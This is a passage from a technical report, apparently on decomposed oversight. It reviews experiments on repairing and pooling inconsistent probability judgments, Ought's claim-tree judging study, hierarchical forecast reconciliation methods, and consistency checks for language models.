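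Predd and colleagues give figures for five panels, in which each judge estimated the chances of 34 events. Ten were basic events, such as one stock doing well, and 24 were combinations of two basic events. The Brier scores below separate the effect of repairing each judge's answers from the effect of pooling the panel's answers.

| Panel | Judges | Original answers | Each judge repaired | Plain average | Pooled and repaired |
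|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students on stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Students on the economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball fans, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball fans, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston homeowners on house prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each judge separately lowered the score by 9% to 19%. Pooling and repairing the whole panel beat a plain average by 3% to 14%. The largest advantage was on the stock panel, whose questions came from 30 basic events instead of 10. Fewer of its judges would have answered the same question, so a plain average would have had fewer answers to combine.

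Some of these answers were poor even after repair. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the average business student or homeowner scored, with or without individual repair.

A measure that the theorem doesn't cover is a better test of whether repair brings out real knowledge. Predd and colleagues used one they call slope, which is the average probability a judge gave to events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Repairing each judge's answers raised slope in all five panels, from 13 to 21 percentage points for the homeowners. Pooling each panel's answers then improved Brier scores but lowered slope slightly in four of the five panels, so the pooled answers separated true events from false ones a little less well.

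The experiment with intelligence analysts is another test that the theorem doesn't cover, because Mandel and colleagues measured absolute error. They compared the analysts' answers for the four tribes with the probabilities from Bayes' theorem, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% on the assumption that the traits are independent within each tribe. The original answers were off by 23 percentage points on average. Coherentizing each analyst's answers reduced this to 15, and averaging the coherentized answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, a combined reduction of 61%.

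Coherentizing removed the analysts' overall bias toward answers that were too high. It did much less about their poor grasp of which tribes were more likely, because subtracting the same amount from all four answers doesn't change their order. The analysts' rankings correlated only weakly with the correct one, at 0.24 without the standard method and 0.29 with it.

When the researchers drew the four probabilities at random, coherentizing cut the average error from 33 points to 21, an even larger improvement than it made to the analysts' answers. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave every tribe 25% would have been off by 13.5 points, which is less than the analysts' average error after coherentizing. A large improvement from coherentizing is therefore weak evidence of how much the answerers know.

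Averaging also reduced the error of the random answers about as much as it reduced the analysts' error, because averages of random answers settle near 25% for each tribe. But only the real analysts' combined ranking of the tribes improved, and it improved steadily as the group grew. This is good evidence that the analysts had some knowledge that the noise in their individual answers obscured. Groups of three were enough to achieve most of the reduction in error.

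The error also depended on how the answers were repaired. Dividing each analyst's answers by their total reduced it to 13 points, compared with 15 when equal amounts were subtracted. Mandel and colleagues don't treat this as a general ranking of the two methods, because all the analysts worked on a single case with one set of correct answers.

### Trusting consistent judges more

Coherence weighting gives more influence to judges whose answers needed less repair. The researchers measure each judge's inconsistency as the distance between the original and repaired answers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common rule then sets

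weight = e^(−β × distance)

where β controls how severely the rule penalises inconsistency. If β is 0, everyone has the same weight. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%. These add up to 120%, so the repair lowers each by 5 points and the distance is 0.10. With β at 5, this analyst's weight is 0.61. Someone who says 50% for every tribe is at a distance of 0.50 and gets a weight of 0.08.

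The largest test used nearly half a million estimates from the panel of about 16,000 people who forecast the 2008 US presidential election, about 30 each. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting these estimates by two measures of credibility was significantly more accurate than ordinary coherentization and took about as long to run.

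Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked for extra probabilities to measure each person's consistency. In their two experiments, 58 psychology students judged how likely statements on 60 general-knowledge topics were to be true. For the first moon landing, the statements were that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin. Adjusting the answers to make them consistent and giving more weight to the more consistent judges improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

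An example with four invented judges shows what this kind of weighting rewards. Each judge's first two answers must add up to the third, because only one man can have been first. The weights again use β = 5.

| Judge | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Is certain of the wrong answer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Has a vague idea | 60% | 40% | 70% | 0.42 |
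| Says 50% to everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.24 |

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these two experiments and four others to find out when weighting works. They repaired everyone's answers before comparing weighted and unweighted averages, so the results measure what weighting adds beyond repair. On the general-knowledge questions, weighting reduced absolute error by up to 21.4%. In the other four experiments, 2,858 participants worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from percentages they were given, and weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Both figures are the best results among many combinations of group size and weighting rule, so anyone choosing a rule in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

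Collins and colleagues propose different reasons for the two results. The turtle questions have answers that follow from Bayes' theorem, so people who reason correctly are both coherent and accurate. On the general-knowledge questions, people can be coherent without reasoning about probability. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers to all the statements, because true answers are consistent with each other.

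The timing of the questions supports this explanation. In one general-knowledge experiment, the students judged all the statements on a topic in a row. In the other, they judged one statement from every topic before returning to the first topic. Weighting helped more in the second experiment, even though spacing out related statements makes it harder to stay consistent. People who know the answer don't need to remember what they said earlier, while people who are guessing can no longer adjust a new answer to fit the old ones. An auditor of decomposed work can do the same by giving an answerer related subquestions in separate sessions.

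Weighting fails when people are coherent for some other reason. The table's confidently wrong judge gets the same weight as the expert for every choice of β. If such people are common on a question, weighting can make the panel worse by reducing the influence of those who had doubts.

People who say 50% to everything can also be coherent under some constraints. The fourth judge fails the check in the table but would pass one comparing "Armstrong was first" with "Armstrong was not first", since the two answers add up to 100%. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left this comparison out of the weights.

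In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to every question. This satisfied the constraints but was off by about 25 points on average. Under the harshest weighting rule, some groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four people, whom the rule gave a lot of influence.

Consistency on one set of questions is also a weak guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues based each student's weight on consistency across the other 59 topics, weighting helped only slightly if the students had answered related statements far apart, and hardly at all if they had answered them together. Weighting transferred better between turtle questions, because they all require the same method. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) similarly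 found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones, although coherentization improved accuracy in every case they tested.

For the intelligence analysts, weighting was slightly worse than a plain average of the repaired answers. Mandel and colleagues suggest that repair had already captured most of the possible gain, because the task supplied all the relevant information and left no differences in background knowledge to exploit. But weighting worked well in the turtle task, which also supplied all the relevant information. The constraints may explain the difference. A participant in the turtle task had to find the right answer, or something close to it, to satisfy Bayes' theorem with the percentages supplied, whereas an analyst could make the probabilities for four tribes add up to 100% without using the evidence at all.

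### Judges who each see one step

The experiments above used questions whose answers researchers could look up or calculate. The experiment Ought reported in January 2020 is closer to decomposed oversight because its judges evaluated parts of an argument about a text they had not read.

An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a main claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Judges gave 2,722 probabilities, with at least four judges for every step.

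Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims came between the main claim and the quotations. This made about four steps per tree, and the tree counted as true only if every step passed.

Judges often disagreed, so Ought combined their probabilities for each step by taking a chosen percentile. The step passed if the value at that percentile was above a chosen threshold. For example, with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, a step passes only if roughly three-quarters of its judges give it a probability above 50%.

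The results below use the settings that worked best at each depth. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| Depth | Precision | Recall | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Ought picked these settings after seeing the data, aiming for the highest recall with a precision above 80%. This can make the results look better than they are, as the first row shows. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right on only 20 of 51 claims. The chosen setting still gave them perfect precision by accepting just two claims. The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, which an overseer who wants to break up longer arguments would need to know.

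Other pooling rules gave quite different results at depth 2. The counts in the last two columns follow from the rates that Ought published.

| Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Claims accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 90% | 38% | 10 | 16 |
| 25th, 50% | 60% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 50th, 75% | 60% | 25% | 10 | 22 |

The most accurate rule uses almost the lowest probability any judge gave, so a single sceptic can block a step. The rule probably worked because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average probability was above 50% for most steps, even for claims that the experts had written to be false.

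A short quotation can mislead everyone who sees it. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The full review made this fairly clear, but no short passage did, and the second expert could reply only with a quotation of up to 200 characters. Adding more judges wouldn't have helped, since they would have seen the same quotations.

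Judges also overlooked missing evidence. In one tree, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a banned film was reaching audiences and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the political statements were reaching audiences, which doesn't follow and wasn't true. Ought found this kind of oversight in eight of the trees that judges wrongly accepted. The rebuttals couldn't point out the missing evidence, because a quotation from a review can't show what the review leaves out.

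These results come from one small experiment. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments for them, and chose claims that suited small trees, so judges might do better or worse on arguments that arise naturally.

### Detecting the lean without correct answers

Because the experts had labelled the claims, Ought could see that its judges leaned towards "true". Two constraints might have revealed this without labels, but Ought tested neither.

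An auditor could show some judges a claim and others its opposite, with the same quotations. Using different judges prevents anyone from adjusting one answer to fit the other. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%, so a higher total would show that judges favour whatever statement they are reading. For example, judges might give the original claim 65% because the quotations support it or because of this bias.

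| Why judges say 65% | Claim | Opposite claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tend to agree with any statement | 65% | 65% | 130% |
| The quotations mislead them | 65% | 35% | 100% |

The check can detect judges' habit of agreeing, but not the effect of misleading quotations. A small residual wouldn't prove much either, because Idson and colleagues found that the answers to yes-or-no questions can total more or less than 100%.

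The auditor would also need many judgements. If individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points and seven independent judges assess each version, the total has a standard error of about 16 points. With 200 judgements for each version, spread over many claims, the standard error falls to 3 points. The check could therefore detect a lean across the whole panel long before it could identify which steps it had affected.

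The other constraint is the base rate. Well-calibrated probabilities average out to the share of claims that are true, which was about half for the main claims. If the judges' average for the main claims were 65%, the auditor would know that it was about 15 points too high, whether the cause was misleading quotations or a habit of agreeing. This works for judges who see a main claim and its quotations, as at depth 1. It doesn't work for individual steps at depth 2, because the judges of a main claim there had to assume that its subclaims were true, and nobody knew in advance what share of the subclaims were.

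Judges can also match the base rate without knowing which claims are true. At depth 0, the median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, which fits a base rate of one half but gives no information about any claim. This result also suggests that the lean came from the quotations rather than from a general habit of agreeing. If so, checking the judges' probabilities against the base rate would have been more likely to expose the lean than checking them on opposite claims.

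An auditor who used the base rate to choose a pooling rule could be misled. Of the three rules for depth 2, the 25th-percentile rule comes closest to accepting the right number of claims. It accepts 20, and 24 were true. But it misses 12 true claims and accepts eight false ones, and it looks better only because most of these errors cancel in the count. The 1st-percentile rule accepts only ten claims but gives 16 wrong verdicts, four fewer than the 25th-percentile rule.

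## Hierarchical forecast reconciliation and its tests on real data

Governments and companies often forecast a total and its parts separately. For example, a national tourist office might predict next year's visitor nights for the whole country while regional offices predict their own, and the regional figures rarely add up to the national one. Forecast reconciliation adjusts the figures so that they add up. The method resembles the least-squares repair of probabilities, except that forecasters eventually learn the true figures. After a few years they know how wrong each office tends to be and can use that record to decide which forecasts to adjust most.

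### From separate forecasts to a matching set

In an invented example, the national office forecasts 100 million visitor nights, the North forecasts 60 million and the South forecasts 50 million. The regional forecasts add up to 10 million more than the national one.

The two traditional methods each keep the forecasts at one level and recalculate those at the other. The bottom-up method keeps the regional forecasts and replaces the national figure with their sum, 110. The top-down method keeps the national figure of 100 and divides it among the regions in their past proportions. If the North usually gets 52% of the nights, the regional figures become 52 and 48. Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, explain that the choice involves a trade-off because detailed data are noisy, while totals hide local patterns.

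*Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* proposed forecasting every series at every level and then combining all the forecasts. The general form is

ỹ = S G ŷ

Here ŷ is the list of base forecasts, meaning the original ones (100, 60 and 50), and ỹ is the list of reconciled forecasts. The matrix G turns the base forecasts into one new figure for each bottom-level series, in this case the two regions. The summing matrix S then adds those figures up to give every series in the hierarchy. It has a 1 wherever a region counts towards a series:

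| Series | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 1 | 1 |
| North | 1 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 1 |

Because the summing by S comes last, the results are coherent for any G, and the methods differ only in their choice of G. In the bottom-up method, G keeps the regional forecasts and drops the national one.

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, introduced the minimum-trace choice:

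G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹

W is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors. Its diagonal entries are the variance of each forecast's error, and its other entries measure how much the errors of two forecasts move together. S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and ⁻¹ denotes a matrix inverse. This choice of G minimises the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the reconciled errors' covariance matrix, which is the total error variance across all the series. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) still calls this choice the state of the art for forecasts that give a single number.

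### How the weights share out a mismatch

If the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to a simple rule. Each forecast absorbs part of the mismatch of 10 in proportion to its error variance:

change = 10 × its error variance / sum of all the error variances

The national forecast goes up by its share, and the regional forecasts come down by theirs.

| Error variances (nation, North, South) | Nation | North | South |
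|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Equal | 103.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| 1, 4 and 1 | 101.7 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| 0, 1 and 1 (total known to be exactly 100) | 100 | 55 | 45 |

With equal variances, each forecast moves by a third of the mismatch. If the North's variance is four times each of the others', the North's forecast moves by two-thirds of it. If the total is certain, only the regional forecasts move, and their adjustments add up to the whole mismatch.

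In *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to read these results as weighted averages. The North has a direct forecast of 60 and an indirect forecast of 50, which is the national forecast minus the South's. When the national, North and South forecasts have variances of 1, 4 and 1, the direct forecast has a variance of 4 and the indirect one has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The best average weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its variance, so the direct forecast gets one-third and the indirect one two-thirds, which gives 53.3. Li and colleagues prove that minimum trace always amounts to a set of such averages, one for each bottom-level series.

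A known total needs a different version of the formula, because a W with a variance of zero has no inverse. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) gives an equivalent one that starts from the residuals:

ỹ = ŷ − WH(H′WH)⁻¹H′ŷ

H′ŷ is the list of residuals, and the matrix in front of it sets how much of each residual goes to each forecast. This version works when a variance is zero and gives 55 and 45 in the last row of the table.

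W can also account for errors that forecasters share. Suppose all three variances are 1, but the regional offices use the same survey and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The reconciled forecasts are then 102.1, 56.0 and 46.0. The regional forecasts are adjusted more than they were with independent errors, because two offices that tend to be wrong together are more likely to have caused the mismatch.

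In a large hierarchy, the adjustments can be hard to explain. Li and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose forecast for bottled water in one store changes because of forecasts for unrelated products and distant regions. The change may be statistically sound, but the store's manager will struggle to see the reason for it.

### Where the weights come from

Forecasters estimate W by comparing their past forecasts with what happened, so the weights depend on ground truth from earlier periods.

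The 2011 method called for the covariance matrix of the "coherency errors", which are the differences between base and reconciled forecasts. According to *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the data can't determine that matrix. In practice, researchers used equal weights until Wickramasuriya and colleagues justified replacing the coherency-error matrix with the covariance matrix of the forecast errors.

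The example shows why past mismatches can't replace past outcomes. If the three offices' errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the mismatch is the sum of their error variances. A long record of mismatches might show that this sum is 6, but the individual variances could be 1, 4 and 1, or 2, 2 and 2, or 1, 1 and 4. Each set gives different reconciled forecasts, and recording more mismatches won't help the auditor choose between them.

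Even with past outcomes, W is hard to estimate. For a hierarchy of 112 series, it has 6,328 distinct variances and covariances, but ten years of monthly data give only 120 errors per series. A common remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated covariances towards zero. A simpler option is to keep only the variances and treat the errors as uncorrelated.

Mistakes in W carry over into the weights. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) points out that minimum trace is optimal only if W is known. Treating an estimate of W as exact makes the reconciled forecasts look more certain than they are. Even with the correct W, minimum trace minimises only the expected error, and *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) notes that reconciliation can still make the forecasts worse on a particular occasion.

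### When a forecaster is biased

The minimum-trace method assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased. It also requires GS = I, where I is the identity matrix, so forecasts that already add up stay unchanged. If both conditions hold, the reconciled forecasts are unbiased too.

If one office's forecast is biased, reconciliation passes part of that bias to the others, much as repairing the transport shares made correct answers wrong. Suppose the true figures are 100, 50 and 50, and the North's forecast is always about 10 too high.

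The harm can be greater if the biased office's errors also vary very little. In the table, the North's errors have a variance of 1 around their average, and the other two offices' errors have a variance of 4.

| Method | Nation | North | South | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 100 | 50 | 50 | |
| Base forecasts | 100 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Equal weights | 103.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 67 |
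| Weights from variances of 4, 1 and 4 | 104.4 | 58.9 | 45.6 | 119 |
| Weights that also count the North's bias | 100.4 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 0.8 |
| Bias subtracted first | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The North's forecast looks reliable because it varies so little, so the method applies most of the correction to the two offices whose forecasts were right. This makes the total squared error higher than it would be without reconciliation. As with any weighted repair, only the weighted error is sure to fall, and here W⁻¹ weights the North's squared error four times as heavily as the others'.

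Li and colleagues subtract each forecaster's average error before calculating the variances, which removes a steady bias from W. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, don't subtract it, so the North's entry becomes 1 + 10² = 101 and the North absorbs nearly all the correction. Neither version helps if the errors come from the same data that forecasters used to fit their models, since fitting usually brings the average error close to zero.

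Correcting the bias first is better. If the North's past forecasts were 10 too high on average, the auditor can subtract 10 from the new one, which in this example leaves nothing to reconcile. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) tested this on Australian tourism data. Correcting bias and then reconciling was more accurate than doing either alone. The correction requires the bias to persist into the period being forecast.

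Real forecasts rarely meet the full assumption, which Nguyen and colleagues call a very strong requirement. It implies that every forecaster has already used all the useful information in the history of every series. In most published tests, each model uses only the history of its own series, so data from another series could often have improved its forecast.

The guarantee that unbiased forecasts stay unbiased also applies only to linear constraints. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) finds that it can't be proved for non-linear ones, which would include requiring an unemployment rate to equal one forecast divided by another.

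### Dropping, fixing and hedging

Another way to handle a poor forecast is to ignore it. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* (Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya, 2024) presents methods that give some base forecasts no influence and rebuild those series from the others. In the example, the auditor could drop the North's 60 and use 100 − 50 instead. If GS = I, the remaining forecasts must be enough to reconstruct the whole hierarchy, so there must be at least as many of them as there are bottom-level series.

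Wang and colleagues tested this in 500 simulations of a seven-series hierarchy, deliberately spoiling the forecasts for one of the four bottom-level series. The table shows the average change in root mean squared error for one-step-ahead forecasts, with and without their "subset" method for dropping series.

| Weights | All series used | Some dropped | How often the spoiled series stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
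| Equal | −2.1% | −2.4% | 79% |
| From each series' past error variance | −12.4% | −17.3% | 19% |
| Minimum trace | −17.5% | −17.6% | 72% |

Dropping series helped most when the weights came from past error variances. It added little to minimum trace, which had already reduced the spoiled series' influence. With equal weights, which use no past errors, the method usually failed to remove the spoiled series. Past errors were therefore much more useful for finding it than the mismatches in the current forecasts.

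An auditor can also keep a forecast fixed instead of dropping it. *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* (2022) lets experts choose which forecasts must not change, and proves that the reconciled forecasts are unbiased if the base forecasts are. In one of its tests, fixing the top-level forecast improved accuracy overall, with tiny losses at the bottom level. Girolimetto (2024), in *Forecast reconciliation*, compares fixing a higher-level forecast with letting it change.

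Holding the national total fixed is less reliable when that total is a forecast than when it is known. If the national forecast is 100 but the true total is 110, and the two regional forecasts of 60 and 50 are correct, holding the national forecast fixed changes the regional forecasts to 55 and 45. The total squared error rises from 100 to 150, whereas adjusting all three forecasts with equal weights would have reduced it to 67.

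The robust reconciliation method of Aikawa and colleagues allows for uncertainty about W. It resamples the past errors 5,000 times to find a plausible range for each entry of W⁻¹, then chooses the G that minimizes the error on past data under the least favourable values in those ranges. Because the method doesn't impose GS = I, it can also learn to counteract some past biases, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from allowing for uncertainty.

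### Tests on Australian tourism

Nguyen and colleagues used monthly figures from 1998 to 2019 on the nights Australians spent away from home. The hierarchy had one national series, seven states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions. They fitted a standard time-series model, ARIMA, to each series, starting with 120 months of data, and forecast the next 12 months. They repeated this, moving forward a month at a time, until November 2019.

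The table gives the change in mean squared error compared with the base forecasts, over all 12 forecast months. A minus sign means an improvement.

| Method | Nation | States | Zones | Regions | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59.1% | +22.5% | +4.0% | 0% | +34.2% |
| Equal weights | +0.7% | −4.5% | −6.8% | −4.8% | −2.4% |
| Past error variances only | +28.2% | +5.9% | −4.2% | −4.0% | +13.7% |
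| Minimum trace, with shrinkage | +16.1% | +0.4% | −7.2% | −5.7% | +6.0% |

Minimum trace improved the forecasts for zones and regions but made the national forecast considerably worse. The national series accounts for about 48% of the total squared error in this dataset because its values are much larger, so the loss there outweighed the gains elsewhere. Equal weights, which the least-squares guarantee covers, modestly improved accuracy overall.

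The bottom-up result suggests why reconciliation made the national forecast worse. If the 77 regional forecasts had been unbiased and their errors independent, most of the errors would have cancelled in the sum. But the mean squared error of the sum was nearly six times what independence implies. The regional models evidently tended to err in the same direction, and reconciliation added some of that shared error to the national forecast, which had started with less of it.

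The pattern was similar with ETS, a second type of model that handled the trends or seasons in these data better. Minimum trace made the national forecast 10.4% worse and improved the zone forecasts by 3.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results from a method they call information combination. It uses regression to predict each series from the base forecasts for all the series, and doesn't assume that any of those forecasts is unbiased. Its forecasts are automatically coherent because the past outcomes used to fit the regression add up. For the ARIMA forecasts, the best version reduced the mean squared error by 6.3% for the nation, 14.1% for the regions and 9.9% over all series.

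That version used a penalty to keep the coefficients small. Without the penalty, the method had to estimate 112 coefficients for each series from about 120 months of data, and the mean squared error over all series more than quadrupled. An auditor with a short record should therefore be wary of methods that learn many weights from it.

### Tests on retail sales and electricity

Aikawa and colleagues tested several methods on other datasets, using Prophet, a forecasting tool from Meta, for the base forecasts. The table shows the change in root mean squared error, averaged over the series at each level.

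| Data | Level | Bottom-up | Top-down | Minimum trace | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tourism, quarterly | Nation | +113.2% | 0% | −30.2% | −48.1% |
| | States | +22.7% | −1.1% | −38.3% | −19.0% |
| | Zones | 0% | −4.1% | −39.4% | −15.6% |
| Walmart sales, weekly | Total | +12.9% | 0% | −3.3% | −18.3% |
| | States | +11.8% | +24.1% | −4.5% | −19.3% |
| | Stores | 0% | +58.0% | −12.8% | −24.9% |
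| Swiss electricity, daily | Grid | +2.2% | 0% | +5.0% | −5.4% |
| | Two large groups | +1.3% | −3.0% | +0.5% | −10.5% |
| | Four smaller groups | +3.2% | +17.0% | +2.5% | −7.1% |
| | Meters | 0% | +71.7% | +2.1% | +1.3% |

Minimum trace improved forecasts at every level of the tourism and Walmart data, but slightly worsened them at every level of the electricity data. The robust method was best at every level of the Walmart data. On tourism, it beat minimum trace only at the national level. On electricity, it improved forecasts at the higher levels but slightly worsened those for individual meters.

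The tourism results differ sharply from those of Nguyen and colleagues, who found that minimum trace made the national forecast worse. The two tests used different base forecasts, and the quarterly test covered a single period of 12 quarters. The Walmart test covered 21 weeks and the electricity test 19 days. One unusual season could change results like these considerably, so the monthly tourism test, which forecast from many starting points, is stronger evidence of average performance.

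A fourth dataset, on Australian births, is harder to interpret because it lists nine "states and territories", including one labelled AUS, and Australia has only eight. If that entry is the national figure, the hierarchy's total counts every birth twice. Reconciliation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the total would still equal the sum of the nine series.

### How much of the gain comes from the constraint

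When reconciliation does improve forecasts, the constraint may not be the only cause. Reconciliation also combines forecasts made with different information, which can improve accuracy by itself. Nguyen and colleagues separated the two effects by simulating a total and its two parts. A hidden common factor influenced both parts, and each forecaster made the best possible forecast from the history of one series.

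In a second version, the forecaster of one part also knew the next value of the hidden factor. This is like a finance ministry that knows the schedule of government payments when it forecasts public spending. The table gives the sum of the three mean squared errors over 10,000 forecasts.

| Method | Each uses one series' history | One forecaster has advance information |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
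| Equal weights | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| Minimum trace | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 3.952 |

In the first version, minimum trace reconciliation reduced the error by only 0.4%. In the second, it reduced the error by 44%, because it gave the well-informed forecaster's forecast more weight based on past accuracy, and the constraint then used that forecast to improve the forecasts for the other series. Equal weights reduced the error by only 3%.

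This suggests that in decomposed oversight, making answers add up will help most when the answerers know different things and the auditor has some evidence of who knows more. Copies of one model that have all read the same documents have much less distinct information to combine.

### Reconciling answers without past errors

Nguyen and colleagues note that forecasters can check their work later, but nobody ever learns the true values of the components of national accounts, the official estimates of a country's income and spending. An overseer of AI systems may likewise never learn the correct answers to the subquestions.

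Equal weights are the safest default in that situation because the least-squares guarantee holds without a record of errors. However, the gain may be as small as it was for tourism.

Another option, structural scaling, uses only the structure of the question. It assumes that the bottom-level errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, as *Hierarchical forecast reconciliation with machine learning* (2020) explains. Each series' variance is then proportional to the number of bottom-level series it contains. In the example, the national forecast gets a variance of 2 and each region gets 1, so the reconciled figures are 105, 57.5 and 47.5. The assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, whose errors tend to be correlated.

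An overseer could also ask each model the same question many times and estimate its variance from the spread of its answers. This measures noise but not bias, so a consistently wrong model would be assigned a low variance and the correction would fall on the other models, as happened with the steady northern office.

A total that is known exactly can stay fixed. If the overseer has estimated the total from a sample, as with a base rate of rule-breaking, W should include the estimate's error variance. Otherwise, every other answer would have to fit the estimate, even if the sample was small or unlucky.

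The best substitute for a record of past errors is a set of verified answers to similar questions. Even a few help correct bias. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 4, the average error over ten verified answers has a standard error of about 1.3, which is precise enough to reveal a bias of 10. The same ten answers give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the errors are normally distributed, the true variance could plausibly range from about half to more than three times the estimate. An overseer with few verified answers should therefore use them to correct each model's bias first and keep the weights simple.

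## Experiments that measure inconsistency in language models

Language models break constraints, as people and forecasting offices do. An auditor can measure how badly they do so even if nobody ever learns the correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing models this way on tasks that people can't grade. The tester asks questions linked by a rule that any correct answers must obey, then looks for answers that break it. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

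One experiment tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, for consistency. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after such a move in 0.05% of 400,000 positions. In one position from a master-level game, playing the move Leela recommended cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. Such failures are rare in a strong engine, so random testing finds them slowly. In a related check, which rotates or mirrors the board, an algorithm that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

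GPT-4 failed simpler checks. Its forecasts of sporting records sometimes got worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do.

### Measuring inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

An auditor needs a common scale to compare breaches of different rules. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses arbitrage profit, the gain a bettor could guarantee by treating a model's probabilities as prices.

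In one case, a model answered three separate questions about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

The table shows the bets that exploit this. A full ticket pays 1 if its event happens. The last four columns form the event-by-outcome matrix, which has a 1 wherever an outcome makes an event happen.

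| Event | Stated probability | Bet | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bettor pays 0.2611 for the first two bets and receives 0.2722 for the third, a gain of 0.0111. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one bet and pays out a third on another, which cancel. Otherwise no bet pays out, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 in every outcome.

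With more events, a computer has to find the best bets. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, Mᵢⱼ the matrix entry for event i and outcome j, and bᵢ the stake on event i, which is negative for a sale. The arbitrage profit is the largest z for which some set of stakes satisfies

z ≤ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) for every outcome j, with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The right-hand side of the first condition is the bettor's profit in outcome j, so z is the profit in the worst outcome. The second condition limits the total stake, since otherwise the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

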